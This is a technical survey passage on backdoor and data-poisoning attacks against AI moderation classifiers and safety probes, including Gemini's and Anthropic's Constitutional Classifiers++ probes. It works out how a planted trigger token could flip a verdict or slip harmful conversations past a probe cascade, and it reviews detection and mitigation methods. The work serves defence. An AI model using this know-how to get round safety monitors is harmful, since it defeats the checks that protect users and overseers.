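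fastText is still common in this kind of work, but recent recipes use it mainly for other jobs. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the institute behind Dolma, describes a fastText filter that recognises English text, alongside lists of banned web addresses and rules about length and repetition. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) uses fastText to separate high-quality Arabic text from low-quality text. Quality filters of this type can learn the wrong lesson too. According to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), a fastText filter rejected well-written news articles, perhaps because its examples of good text were mostly questions and answers. The style of a text had become a sign of its quality, without any attacker.

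For toxicity, several recent corpora rely on larger models:

| Corpus or model | Toxicity filter | What the filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| *Apertus* (2025) | Two-layer network on document embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa | The 5% of documents in each language with the highest scores |
| *Common Corpus* (2025) | Celadon, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model that scores five kinds of toxicity | Harmful content in historical and other public-domain texts |

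Celadon processes 100,000 texts in five minutes, compared with 3.4 hours for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model of similar accuracy, so developers no longer have to rely on word averages for a fast filter. The share of text filtered out also varies. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that its developers set aside 2.9 million Portuguese documents for toxicity, less than 1 per cent of the collection, while the Apertus rule always removes 5 per cent.

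*From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German language model whose developers filtered texts with an even simpler average. They discarded texts in which the share of profane words exceeded a limit. That share is the average of token scores if every listed word scores 1 and every other word 0. One listed word in a page of 1,000 words raises the average by only 0.001, so one word alone can't get a long page discarded. No word has a negative score, so one special token can't cancel out a text's profanity either, though adding neutral words can still dilute it.

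Classifiers for requests to AI systems also use pooled text vectors. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry in a research competition, classified Arabic prompts as safe or unsafe. Its best system applied logistic regression, a linear head, to embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3 model. More complex classifiers like random forests did worse on the same embeddings. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) uses embeddings from the BGE family and scales them to length 1.

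*Reflex-Guard* argues that pooling reduces the effect of token-level noise, including gibberish strings that attackers compute and append to a request. Pooling does this for a token with an ordinary vector in a long text, but not for a planted token whose vector is long enough. Chen and colleagues found 15 to 20 sticky tokens in each of three versions of BGE. In their classification tests on one of these versions, the sticky tokens did about the same damage as random tokens, so there is no sign yet that they threaten a filter like this one.

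A few guards don't use embeddings. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests classifiers that run on CPUs and use counts of words and short word sequences. One such classifier caught 85 per cent of the texts it should have flagged, and in another test, a version that also counted letter sequences caught half. If the classifier is linear, as is usual for word counts, every word has a fixed weight and the earlier algebra applies almost unchanged. It is unclear whether anyone has released a guard model that averages static word embeddings, as the simple classifier does. The guard models in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues are all transformers.

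### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Activation probes make the averaging formula much more relevant to the largest AI systems. A probe needs little extra compute because the language model already computes the activations while processing a request. In Kramár and colleagues' study, the best probes made about as few errors as a separate language model while using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

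The researchers trained their cyberattack probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 examples, and tested them on prompts unlike those in the training data. The plain average missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts. It also did badly on jailbreaks, which use known tricks to disguise a harmful request, and on conversations that turn harmful only after several messages.

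| Classifier | Jailbreaks missed (%) | Harmful conversations missed (%) | Harmless security conversations flagged (%) | Weighted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 70.48 | 63.32 | 8.20 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 2.95 | 5.41 | 75.41 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 2.40 | 35.91 | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 2.41 | 26.25 | 11.48 | 2.64 |
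| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.74 | 13.51 | 19.67 | 2.04 |

The weighted error combines all the tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The running average did worse on this measure than the plain average, even though it caught far more attacks. It gives the latest token half the total weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. If the preceding tokens average −2, a single token with a score above 2 makes the average positive, so the probe raises many false alarms, flagging 13.55 per cent of long harmless prompts.

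The figures for the plain average may understate how well linear probes can perform. On twelve public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for an earlier team's logistic regression. They attribute the gap to training settings that suited larger probes. But the settings can't explain all of the plain average's poor results, because a probe trained the same way missed few jailbreaks when it used the running average.

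The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, to try about 2,500 probe designs. Both of the designs they picked for further tests also moved away from averaging and used something like MultiMax, which uses the highest token scores. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much.

Google has since put misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that deployment, but they don't name the design Google chose. Their preferred probe wasn't a plain average, so the flip condition may not describe the deployed one.

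### Anthropic's probe and its smoothed scores

Anthropic described a similar system in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe to watch a conversation while Claude is still writing its answer. The probe therefore can't wait for the whole text. It gives every token a logit, and in training the program averages these over the last 16 tokens:

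$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(w \cdot x_{t-k} + b\right)$$

Here $x_t$ contains the activations for token $t$ from all of the model's layers. Cunningham and colleagues introduced the averaging because a single token with an unusually high score could otherwise get an entire conversation flagged. If the other 15 tokens have a logit of −2, one token needs a logit above 30 to make the average positive. In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with a running average, which requires storing only one number.

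A window also limits the effect of a token with a very low score. Suppose every token in a harmful passage has a logit of 2, and someone inserts a token with a logit of −46. The score drops to −1 in every window that contains the inserted token, but returns to 2 sixteen tokens later. Since the system acts as soon as the score crosses the threshold, a long harmful answer would still set it off. This calculation assumes that the inserted token doesn't change the other tokens' scores.

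A harmful conversation may begin with a harmless question, and training a probe on the whole conversation with a standard loss would train it to flag that question too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each position in proportion to $e^{\bar{z}_t}$, which concentrates training on the positions that look most harmful. In a poisoned example, the same weighting would concentrate the correction on the passages the attacker wants to get through. Nobody has reported whether this makes a probe easier to poison.

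The best probe let through about 1.4 per cent of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts collected from human testers. It almost matched a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Removing the smoothing, removing the weighting or using fewer layers made the probe worse. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their logits worked better than using either alone.

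The production version uses both in sequence. The probe checks everything, and only if its score exceeds a threshold does the second classifier examine the conversation. The final score is then

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

This arrangement would make a backdoor in the probe more useful for getting harmful conversations through than for getting harmless ones refused. A trigger that keeps the probe's score low would let a harmful conversation through without the second classifier running at all. Raising the score would only send a harmless conversation to the second classifier, whose score could still outweigh the probe's. If that classifier gave a logit of −5 and the threshold for refusal were zero, the probe's logit would have to exceed 4.1 for the conversation to be refused.

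Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a classifier records its verdicts without enforcing them. The probe forwarded about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05 per cent. Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious weakness, but no single method that worked on all eight test questions. These are good results against people looking for weaknesses from outside, but they give little information about a backdoor with a secret trigger.

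### Why one token can affect a whole conversation

A linear probe resembles the simple classifier, except that it averages activations. These depend on the preceding text, so a trigger near the beginning can change the score of every later word.

To see how much this matters, suppose a trigger of strength $T$ also lowers the scores of the other $n$ tokens by $d$ on average. The flip condition for a plain average then becomes

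$$T > n(m - d) + (n+1)b$$

The table uses the same values as before, $b = -1$ and $m = 3$.

| Other tokens | Strength needed if d = 0 | Strength needed if d = 1 | Strength needed if d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39 | 19 | 0 is enough |
| 200 | 399 | 199 | 0 is enough |
| 1,000 | 1,999 | 999 | 0 is enough |

Once the average score falls by as much as the original logit, the trigger's own score doesn't need to contribute, and a longer message no longer protects against the attack. A trigger halfway through the message can lower only the scores after it, so those scores must fall about twice as far. Smoothing doesn't help, because every later window contains the lowered scores. The simple classifier's condition therefore doesn't limit what one token can do to a probe.

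How large $d$ can become in a real model is unknown and depends on what the attacker can change. An attacker who can alter the language model could train it to produce misleading activations after the trigger. Shen and colleagues did something similar to BERT, and averaging its output vectors hardly protected the classifier. An attacker who can only poison the probe's training data has to work with the activations the model already produces. Like an attacker facing frozen embeddings, they need a trigger that moves the text's vector in a direction that clean texts seldom use.

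A probe that reads all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that Cunningham and colleagues use to estimate costs, would have about 188,000 weights. With that many weights, the clean data is more likely to vary little in at least one direction, but an attacker would still have to find words that move the probe's input in that direction.

Anthropic's labelling method could also hinder an attacker. For their main probe experiments, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the original labels with scores from a larger classifier. If that classifier is clean, it will give a mislabelled harmful conversation a high score, undoing the attacker's change. But a backdoored classifier could pass the attacker's verdict on to the probe.

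### Evidence of attacks

No published experiment seems to have planted a trigger in an activation probe. Such a test would need fairly few resources. The 32 poisoned examples that were enough to backdoor the guard model based on Qwen3 would make up about 1 per cent of a training set as small as the one Kramár and colleagues used. *Rapid Poison* (2026) tested an attack on a related kind of system, a classifier that learns from newly discovered jailbreaks. Poisoning 1 per cent of the classifier's training data made it miss 87 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

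The reported attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal's malware labels involved no known trigger. A lack of public backdoor cases would still be weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful one would look to the operator like an occasional missed message, and a company that discovered one would have reasons not to publish it.

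## Tests of methods that find or remove a trigger

If a classifier averages embeddings, anyone who has its weights can look for a trigger before an attacker uses it. They can calculate how much each token in the vocabulary shifts the verdict and check for one that shifts it far too much. In deeper models, tokens have no fixed effect on the verdict, so researchers have had to look for other signs of a trigger.

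### Scoring the whole vocabulary

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each embedding has 300 numbers. If $E$ is the embedding table, with one row per token, then multiplying it by the weight vector gives every token's score at once:

$$s = Ew$$

This takes 50,000 × 300 = 15 million multiplications, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. The defender needs the embedding table and the linear head, but doesn't need training data, test messages or a guess at the trigger.

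If ordinary tokens score between −6 and 6, a trigger that scores −45, as in the worked example, comes last in the sorted list, more than seven times as far from zero as any other token. A token planted to get harmless text blocked would come first.

The defender can also convert each token's score into the length of message that the token can override, which is easier to judge than a raw score. By the flip condition, one token of strength $T$ changes the verdict on a message with logit $z_0$ only if the message has fewer than $(T - b)/z_0$ tokens. With a bias of −1 and a logit of 2, the trigger, with a score of −45, can flip messages of up to 22 tokens, and an ordinary token with a score of −6 can flip messages of up to three.

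The audit is less reliable when ordinary words also have strong scores. Training correctly gives slurs and threats high scores, so an extreme score doesn't prove tampering. A trigger may also have an unremarkable score, since −4 was enough to flip the verdict on the four-word threat. A person therefore has to read the list, because a meaningless word piece at −5 is more suspicious than "thanks" at −5. Word counts from trusted messages also help, because a strong score is suspicious for a token that rarely appears in them. Such a score may still be innocent if the developer started from published embeddings, where a rare synonym of "hurt" already has a vector similar to that of "hurt".

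An attacker can also spread the effect over several tokens. For the twenty-token message in the worked example, $k$ different triggers flip the verdict if each has a strength above $40/k - 1$. A single trigger must be above 39, but seven triggers must each be above only about 4.7, so seven tokens at −5, which is within the ordinary range, are enough. An untampered classifier with seven harmless words at −5 can be fooled just as easily.

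If fastText stores embeddings for word pairs, a pair can have an extreme score even if both of its words have ordinary ones. The audit must then include the 10 million slots that hold the pairs, which takes 3 billion multiplications and is still quick. But 50,000 tokens form 2.5 billion ordered pairs, so each extreme slot leaves the defender with about 250 candidate phrases. If the classifier rescales the pooled vector to length 1, the defender must also check the lengths of the embeddings, because a long embedding can then flip a verdict even if its token's score is zero.

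### Filtering the training data

A defender can measure a word's influence on a deep network by tracking changes in the network's internal values. Chen and Dai (2020) used this idea to clean a poisoned training set in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, a follow-up to their attack on film reviews. Their defender has the training data and the network trained on it, but no data known to be clean.

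Chen and Dai scored word $i$ by adding two changes in the LSTM's running memory, a vector $h$:

$$f_i = \lVert h_i - h_{i-1} \rVert_\infty + \lVert h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{end}}^{(-i)} \rVert_\infty$$

The first term is the change when the network reads the word. The second is the change in the final memory from deleting the word from the text. The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest change in any single entry of the vector. The second term resembles a token score, because in a classifier that averages word scores, deleting a word with score $s$ from a text of $n$ words with mean score $m$ changes the logit by $(m - s)/(n - 1)$.

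The program keeps the five highest-scoring words of each text as its keywords. For each keyword and label it then computes

$$g = \bar{f} \cdot \log_{10} c \cdot \log_{10}\frac{(0.1D)^2}{c}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the word's average score, $c$ is the number of texts with that label in which it was a keyword, and $D$ is the number of training texts. The two logarithms favour words that are keywords in many texts but not in most of them. Their product is zero for a word that is a keyword only once and peaks when $c$ is a tenth of the training set. The program picks the word with the highest $g$, deletes every text that has it as a keyword, and trains a new network on the rest.

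Chen and Dai tested the method on 24 poisoned networks, made from six trigger sentences and four datasets, with poisoning rates of 2 to 4 per cent. In every case, more than 90 per cent of the texts it deleted were poisoned, and it found more than 91 per cent of the poisoned texts. The retrained networks were within 4 points of clean networks in accuracy.

The method assumes a single backdoor whose trigger appears in many texts. With 32 poisoned texts among 33,000, which was about enough in Anthropic's study, the product of the two logarithms is 8.3, out of a maximum of 12.4. The trigger would then need an average score about one and a half times as high to match an ordinary word with the most favourable count.

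### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A company that downloads a finished classifier usually has no training data to filter. In *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers*, Guo, Wang and Cohn (2022) instead searched for a short phrase that makes the classifier give one label to almost any text. The search needs the model's weights and about fifty clean texts for each label.

The program starts with a random word at the beginning of the texts and computes $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's embedding. Multiplying the embedding table $E$ by $g$ estimates how much the loss would change if each vocabulary word replaced the random one. For an averaging classifier, the gradient points along the weight vector, so $Eg$ ranks the words exactly as the score audit does. For a deep network, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the embedding, and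 swapping words changes it by a large amount. The program therefore tries the best candidates on real texts, removes them from the list and starts again from another random word.

Guo and colleagues reconstructed phrases of only one or two words. Longer phrases produced false alarms, because enough unpleasant words will make almost any review negative. For each label, the researchers took the ten phrases that changed the most verdicts. They then calculated

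$$\text{gap} = (\text{median rate for the suspected label} - \text{median rate for the other labels}) + \text{best rate}$$

where each rate is the share of texts that a phrase moves to the label. A gap above 1 counted as evidence of a backdoor.

Among 53 tampered and 11 clean models, the method had a recall of 0.981 and a precision of 0.946, which corresponds to 52 backdoors found, one missed and three false alarms. All three clean classifiers for offensive tweets, one for each type of network, exceeded the threshold, so they seem to account for every false alarm.

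This is a serious weakness for moderation. Two offensive words at the beginning made a clean classifier call nearly every harmless tweet offensive, while the best phrases for making offensive tweets pass as harmless worked only about 40 per cent of the time. Those rates alone would produce a gap of roughly 1.6. A backdoor that gets offensive tweets through would raise the lower rate, which could shrink the gap. That may be why one tweet classifier backdoored with the method of Kurita and colleagues had a gap of only 1.04. Guo and colleagues recommend reading the top ten phrases before deciding, which would help distinguish insults from a meaningless token.

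The search also failed to reconstruct the trigger when a text generator had written the poisoned examples around a chosen word. The classifier had apparently learned the generator's style, since inserting the word into ordinary texts activated the backdoor less than 10 per cent of the time. The gaps of 1.08 and 1.17 were still large enough to signal a backdoor, compared with 0.95 for a clean classifier.

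### Unlearning abnormal embeddings

Poisoned examples strengthen a trigger's embedding while clean texts hardly affect it, as the derivation for the averaging classifier showed. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used this difference to build a defence for developers who train on untrusted data. They trained only BERT's embeddings on the suspect data and measured how far each token's embedding moved. The difference in movement between trigger tokens and other tokens was about ten times as large as when they trained the whole network.

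The program does this in three rounds and flags the tokens that moved furthest in each. The first round uses the whole network. The second removes BERT's twelve layers, leaving only the embeddings and the final classifier. The third repeats the second after removing the tokens flagged in the second round from the data, so that less conspicuous triggers can show up. In the flagged tokens' rows, the program then replaces each entry that changed by more than the average distance that rows moved. The replacement is the corresponding entry of the padding token, a meaningless filler. Finally, the program fine-tunes the model on a small amount of clean data.

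The second round, which is close to an audit of the simple classifier, was better at finding rare trigger words. On film reviews, the second round alone reduced the attack's success rate from 100 to 7.8 per cent, while the first round alone reduced it to 17.2 per cent. The first round worked better when the trigger was a sentence structure, where context matters more.

Jiang and colleagues also retested older defences, including Chen and Dai's keyword filter. The table gives attack success rates on offensive-language data, where the classifier's task is closest to moderation.

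| Trigger | No defence (%) | After keyword filtering (%) | After token unlearning (%) | Clean accuracy before and after unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100 | 25.26 | 4.04 | 79.51 → 78.93 |
| Fixed sentence | 100 | 100 | 5.17 | 79.68 → 79.12 |
| Writing style | 52.33 | 70.65 | 5.33 | 76.03 → 79.32 |
| Sentence structure | 97.61 | 94.58 | 12.77 | 79.67 → 80.24 |

The keyword filter did far worse in tests by Jiang and colleagues than in its designers' own tests. The designers had built it for the memory of an LSTM, whereas Jiang and colleagues applied it to BERT. The rare-word attack also used more than one word, which breaks the filter's assumption of a single backdoor.

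Token unlearning still worked when only 0.7 per cent of the film reviews were poisoned, lowering the attack's success rate from 92.4 to 7.4 per cent. That is close to the rate Yang and colleagues measured for an untampered BERT, so some of the remaining successes are probably the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

In one ablation test, the researchers gave the flagged tokens back the embeddings they had before training, and a trigger sentence still worked 99.9 per cent of the time. When they used the padding token's values instead, the sentence's success rate fell to 4.9 per cent. This suggests that the higher layers had learned to respond to ordinary words, so restoring those words' embeddings didn't remove the response. The defence seems to work largely by making the model unable to recognise the suspicious words. If those include words that matter for moderation, such as slurs, the classifier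 loses evidence it needs. The accuracy figures show little such damage on this dataset, but they are averages over all texts.

It is unclear how many tokens the model loses in each round. The paper gives the threshold as 0.05 but also writes it as a percentage, so the number could be about 1,500 of BERT's 30,522 tokens or about 15. The larger number fits better with one test, in which doubling the threshold reduced accuracy on film reviews from 91.0 to 87.6 per cent.

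In tests on film reviews with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the attack still succeeded after unlearning in 5.2 per cent of cases when the trigger was a fixed sentence and 22.1 per cent when it was a sentence structure. Jiang and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the method works on more advanced language models. The method also requires the poisoned data, so it cannot help a company that downloads a model whose publisher edited the weights directly.

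### A benchmark of 800 backdoored language models

*ToxScreen* tests whether a defender can find the trigger in a language model without its training data. The defender has the weights and knows what harmful behaviour to look for, but has no clean version of the model and doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with the model. The backdoored models are built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One group misclassifies harmful messages as safe. The other groups stop refusing harmful requests, turn hostile in tone, or speak badly of one person.

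A trigger is much easier to find when the defender knows the target behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built the benchmark, point out in an informal account of earlier runs that a language model contains many harmless patterns that look like backdoors. For example, an instruction to answer in Spanish reliably changes the language of the answer. A defender who searched for any short text with a large effect would find thousands of these patterns. Moderation is a favourable case because the defender knows the attacker wants either harmful text labelled "safe" or harmless text labelled "unsafe".

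For the safety classifiers, the researchers fine-tuned each model to answer with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". They labeled harmful instructions "safe" with the trigger and "unsafe" without it, and always labeled harmless instructions "safe". The table shows the strongest backdoor of this type in each model.

| Model | Harmful messages labelled "safe" without the trigger (%) | With the trigger (%) |
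|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 13 | 100 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 1 | 100 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 14 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1 | 15 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8 | 96 |

The attack succeeded almost completely on four of the six models, so a trigger can override the verdict of a classifier with 70 billion parameters. Size doesn't explain the exceptions. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters resisted this backdoor, but the backdoor against refusals worked best on that model, at 82 per cent. The figure for Gemma is uncertain because the paper's text gives a success rate between 83 and 100 per cent, while the table gives 70. The text describes the search for triggers, which may have used different test messages.

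**Trying the tokens one by one.** The simplest search in *ToxScreen* measures each token's effect by experiment, whereas the score audit calculates it by multiplication. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, inserted each into about 150 messages, and ranked them by how often they produced the attacker's behaviour. This required about 3.6 million messages for each backdoor. Auditing an averaging classifier takes fewer multiplications than the smallest model in *ToxScreen* needs to process one token.

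The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and among the top three in 17. The researchers made the search easier by including the trigger among the candidates and inserting each token at the position used in training. A real defender would have to try the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for the Llama 3 models. Searching for a two-token trigger among the same 24,000 candidate tokens would require trying 576 million pairs.

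The paper's own results contradict its claim that this search finds the trigger wherever the backdoor works. The backdoor in the OLMo classifier worked every time, but its trigger ranked only 23rd. In the Qwen3 classifier the trigger ranked first, but the ranking was meaningless because 97 per cent of the random tokens also changed the verdict.

Without an added token, the same Qwen3 classifier let through only 1 per cent of harmful messages, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. The classifier had probably learned to react to almost any odd token in the trigger's position, because it was trained on messages with the trigger alongside the same messages with nothing added. Appending a few random tokens to known harmful messages would have exposed this fault within minutes, but would not have identified the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues regard such general fragility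 as a warning sign in itself. A more careful attacker would presumably avoid creating it. Most of the benchmark's models also had 10 per cent poisoned training data, far more than the attack in Anthropic's study needed.

Triggers with a meaning were easier to find in one respect, because related words could also activate the backdoor. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a backdoor that suppressed refusals was trained to respond to various names for one American politician, but it also responded to the names of two others up to 97 per cent of the time. A defender who tried any of the three politicians' names would have noticed the backdoor, but couldn't have told which politician the attacker had chosen.

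**Searching by gradient.** *ToxScreen* also used gradients to assemble a five-token string that produces the unwanted behaviour. The search never recovered a planted trigger, but it found other strings that made the models misbehave, as it would in many untampered models. The paper describes these searches for refusals, tone and the targeted person, but not for the safety classifiers, so the failure doesn't directly contradict Guo and colleagues, who searched for one or two words that change a classifier's label. It shows that finding a string that works is poor evidence of a backdoor if the model has many other weaknesses.

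**The curvature check.** To separate planted triggers from accidental ones, the researchers examined which weights the behaviour depends on. For refusals, they first defined a score

$$B = h \cdot d$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations at one position in the model and $d$ is the direction in which activations move when the model refuses. The derivative of $B$ with respect to the weights $\theta$ shows how much the refusal depends on each weight. Differentiating again with respect to the input $x$ shows how this dependence changes when the input changes slightly:

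$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

The researchers summarised this large matrix with one number, $\sigma_1$, the most that it can stretch any vector. For each candidate token $c$ they compared the value with and without the token:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{without } c)}$$

They hypothesised that an ordinary jailbreak lowers the refusal score, but that the score still depends on the usual refusal weights. A planted trigger would instead make the computation bypass those weights, so the score would no longer depend on them and $\rho$ would fall. The check therefore tests both whether a token produces the behaviour and whether $\rho$ is low.

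This check would find nothing in an averaging classifier. If $B$ is the dot product of $w$ with the average of $n$ embeddings and $\theta$ is $w$, then $\sigma_1$ equals $1/\sqrt{n}$ whatever the words are. Inserting any token into a twenty-token message therefore gives the same ratio, about 0.98. The method depends on the layers of a deep network, where an input can change which weights matter.

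In the benchmark, most tokens that caused the behaviour by accident had ratios above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers had ratios below it. However, the paper's method section sets the cut-off at 0.70, and if the cut-off was changed after the results were known, the separation could look better than it is. In the earlier runs that Hughes and colleagues describe, a scan based on curvature recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time, while gradient search never did. Those runs concerned refusals, and the paper doesn't define a corresponding score for a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict, so the check remains untested on the classifiers most relevant here.

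*ToxScreen* also tried to remove backdoors by deleting parts of the models. Deleting half the attention heads reduced the success of the refusal backdoors from about 21 to 10 per cent, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge. Deleting 90 per cent of a model made the backdoor that changed its tone more active, up from 46 per cent to between 61 and 81 per cent, and reduced its general-knowledge score to the level of guessing.

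### Detectors outside their own test conditions

A detector's score on a benchmark depends on how the benchmark's designers trained the tampered models. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested two changes to the intensity of that training, meaning how strongly a model learns from the poisoned examples. On hate-speech data, the share of backdoored models that one detector recognised fell from 100 per cent to zero. Each change made backdoors harder to find in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector.

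The detector that failed completely had learned from weight statistics of clean and tampered models. Those models were all trained with typical settings, and models trained differently no longer resembled them. Two other detectors used gradients to reconstruct triggers. This works only if the loss slopes towards the trigger and is clearly low there, and training intensity affects both. The experiments show that a perfect score on one set of backdoored models doesn't guarantee that a detector will work on another. They covered only one type of model, RoBERTa, and two datasets, so they don't show how often detectors would fail on current guard models.

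The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, started in 2019. Teams submitted detectors, and testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), also found that many detectors were very sensitive to training settings (learning rates and the number of training passes) and to the kind of trigger, though they coped well with a change of model design or source data. Much of the teams' work in each round went into tuning detectors for that round.

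Detectors had mixed results on backdoors that work only some of the time. Reese and colleagues measured detectors by the probability that they rank a random tampered model above a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In a round on question answering, that probability typically fell by less than 0.05 when the backdoors were weaker. In a round on large language models, four detectors had perfect scores on the original test, but the worst of them did no better than guessing on models with weaker backdoors, though this comparison used only 12 tampered models. Weak backdoors still matter in moderation because a sender can often try again. If a trigger works on 30 per cent of messages and each attempt is independent, a sender who tries five different messages has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

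Two approaches were most useful in the programme. Examining the weights for statistical anomalies was fast but became less effective as models grew. Reconstructing triggers took more computation and was arguably the most successful method in the competition. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. But Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The programme did not cover models much above 7 billion parameters.

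Clean models also caused false alarms throughout TrojAI. Some had learned accidental shortcuts that behaved like planted triggers, as the clean tweet classifiers did in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

After finding a trigger, a defender still has to remove the backdoor. If an attacker has changed one row of an averaging classifier's embedding table, restoring that row removes the backdoor completely, but no comparable repair exists for a deep network. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because current methods can weaken a backdoor but can't establish that it is gone. Deleting the discovered trigger from incoming messages may not be enough. Lelle's prompt-injection filter responded to many citations from the same series of standards, so blocking the exact phrase used in training would have left most of the others working.

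## Limiting one token's influence and controlling the training data

An operator who hasn't found a trigger, or isn't sure of having removed it, can still limit how much any single token affects a verdict. In a classifier that averages token scores, this means adding one step to the program that computes the verdict.

### Capping the scores

Suppose the program counts every token score above 6 as 6 and every score below −6 as −6. A trigger with a score of −45, or −4,500, then counts as −6. By the flip condition, the number of triggers $k$ that a message of $n$ tokens needs under a cap of $c$ is

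$$k > \frac{nz_0}{c - b}$$

In the twenty-token example, the original logit $z_0$ is 2 and the bias $b$ is −1, so $k$ must exceed 40/7, or about 5.7. The attacker therefore needs six triggers instead of one. For a 200-token message, the attacker needs 58. At any length, the triggers must make up more than two-ninths of the text.

The cap doesn't stop padding, but it reduces the effect of a trigger with $T = 45$ from that of 46 neutral words to that of 7.

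The cap also weakens genuine evidence of abuse. In "I will hurt you", it lowers the score of "hurt" from 7.8 to 6 and the logit from 1.1 to 0.65, so the platform still blocks the threat. But if a message contains one slur that scores 60 and nineteen other words that score zero, the logit drops from 2 to −0.7 and the message passes. Under the cap, a single word can't get a message of more than six tokens blocked unless other words also raise the score.

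An operator who mainly fears harmful text getting through can limit only the negative scores. If no word can score below zero, a trigger works no better than a neutral word, and the slur still scores 60. This causes more false alarms, because harmless words can no longer offset a harsh one. Take a twenty-word message about killing a computer process, in which "kill" scores 30 and every other word scores −1. The limit raises its logit from −0.45 to 0.5.

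Developers of malware detectors have tested a related measure. Drebin, a detector for Android apps, is a linear classifier with one weight for each feature of an app, and attackers could fool it by adding very few features. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) proposed to train it with a limit on each weight. In the notation of the one-example theorem, with the hinge loss, the training problem becomes

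$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{2}\lVert f \rVert^2 + C\sum \max(0,\; 1 - y\,f\cdot x) \quad\text{with}\quad |f_t| \leq c \text{ for every feature } t$$

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes a simple way to limit one token's influence by clipping any weight that exceeds a set maximum after each training step. The classifier then has to rely on more features, so the attacker has to change more of them.

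*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) compared several linear classifiers on spam and malicious PDF files. The classifier that penalised its largest weight was the most robust when the attacker changed only a few features, but classifiers with an ordinary penalty were safer against many small changes. These results support capping weights as a defence against a few extreme tokens. They don't measure how well capping works against a backdoor, because the attackers only exploited weights learned from unpoisoned data.

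Limiting token weights during training restrains an attacker who poisons the data, because no number of poisoned examples can push a weight past the limit. However, an attacker who edits the weights after training can still exceed it. To prevent this, the program that computes the verdict must also apply the limit, and the attacker must not be able to change that program.

### Trimming and windows

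A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. Yoo and Kwak's federated-learning experiments support the general idea, since their backdoor was stopped when the server combined participants' updates using the median, which trims everything except the middle. But a moderation classifier combines words, and one word can legitimately decide a verdict.

An operator can also cut the message into separate windows of 20 tokens, average each one and use the highest logit. A trigger with $T = 500$ flips the verdict on a 200-token message under plain averaging, with a logit of about −0.5. With windows, the trigger lowers its own window's logit to about −23, but the other windows stay at about 2 and the platform blocks the message.

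The table compares these rules using the same bias and word scores as before. The trimmed mean drops a tenth of the scores at each end, with a minimum of one score per end.

| Rule | Triggers needed to flip a 200-token message, T = 500 | "I will hurt you" | One slur scoring 60 among 19 neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Scores capped at ±6 | 58 | Blocked | Passes |
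| Trimmed mean | 23 | Passes | Passes |
| Highest 20-token window | 11 | Blocked | Blocked |

The trimmed mean does badly on honest messages because it discards the words that matter most. Using windows keeps those words, but each of the eleven triggers needs a strength of only about 37, because it has to outweigh just nineteen words. If all the harmful words are in one window, a single trigger there is enough.

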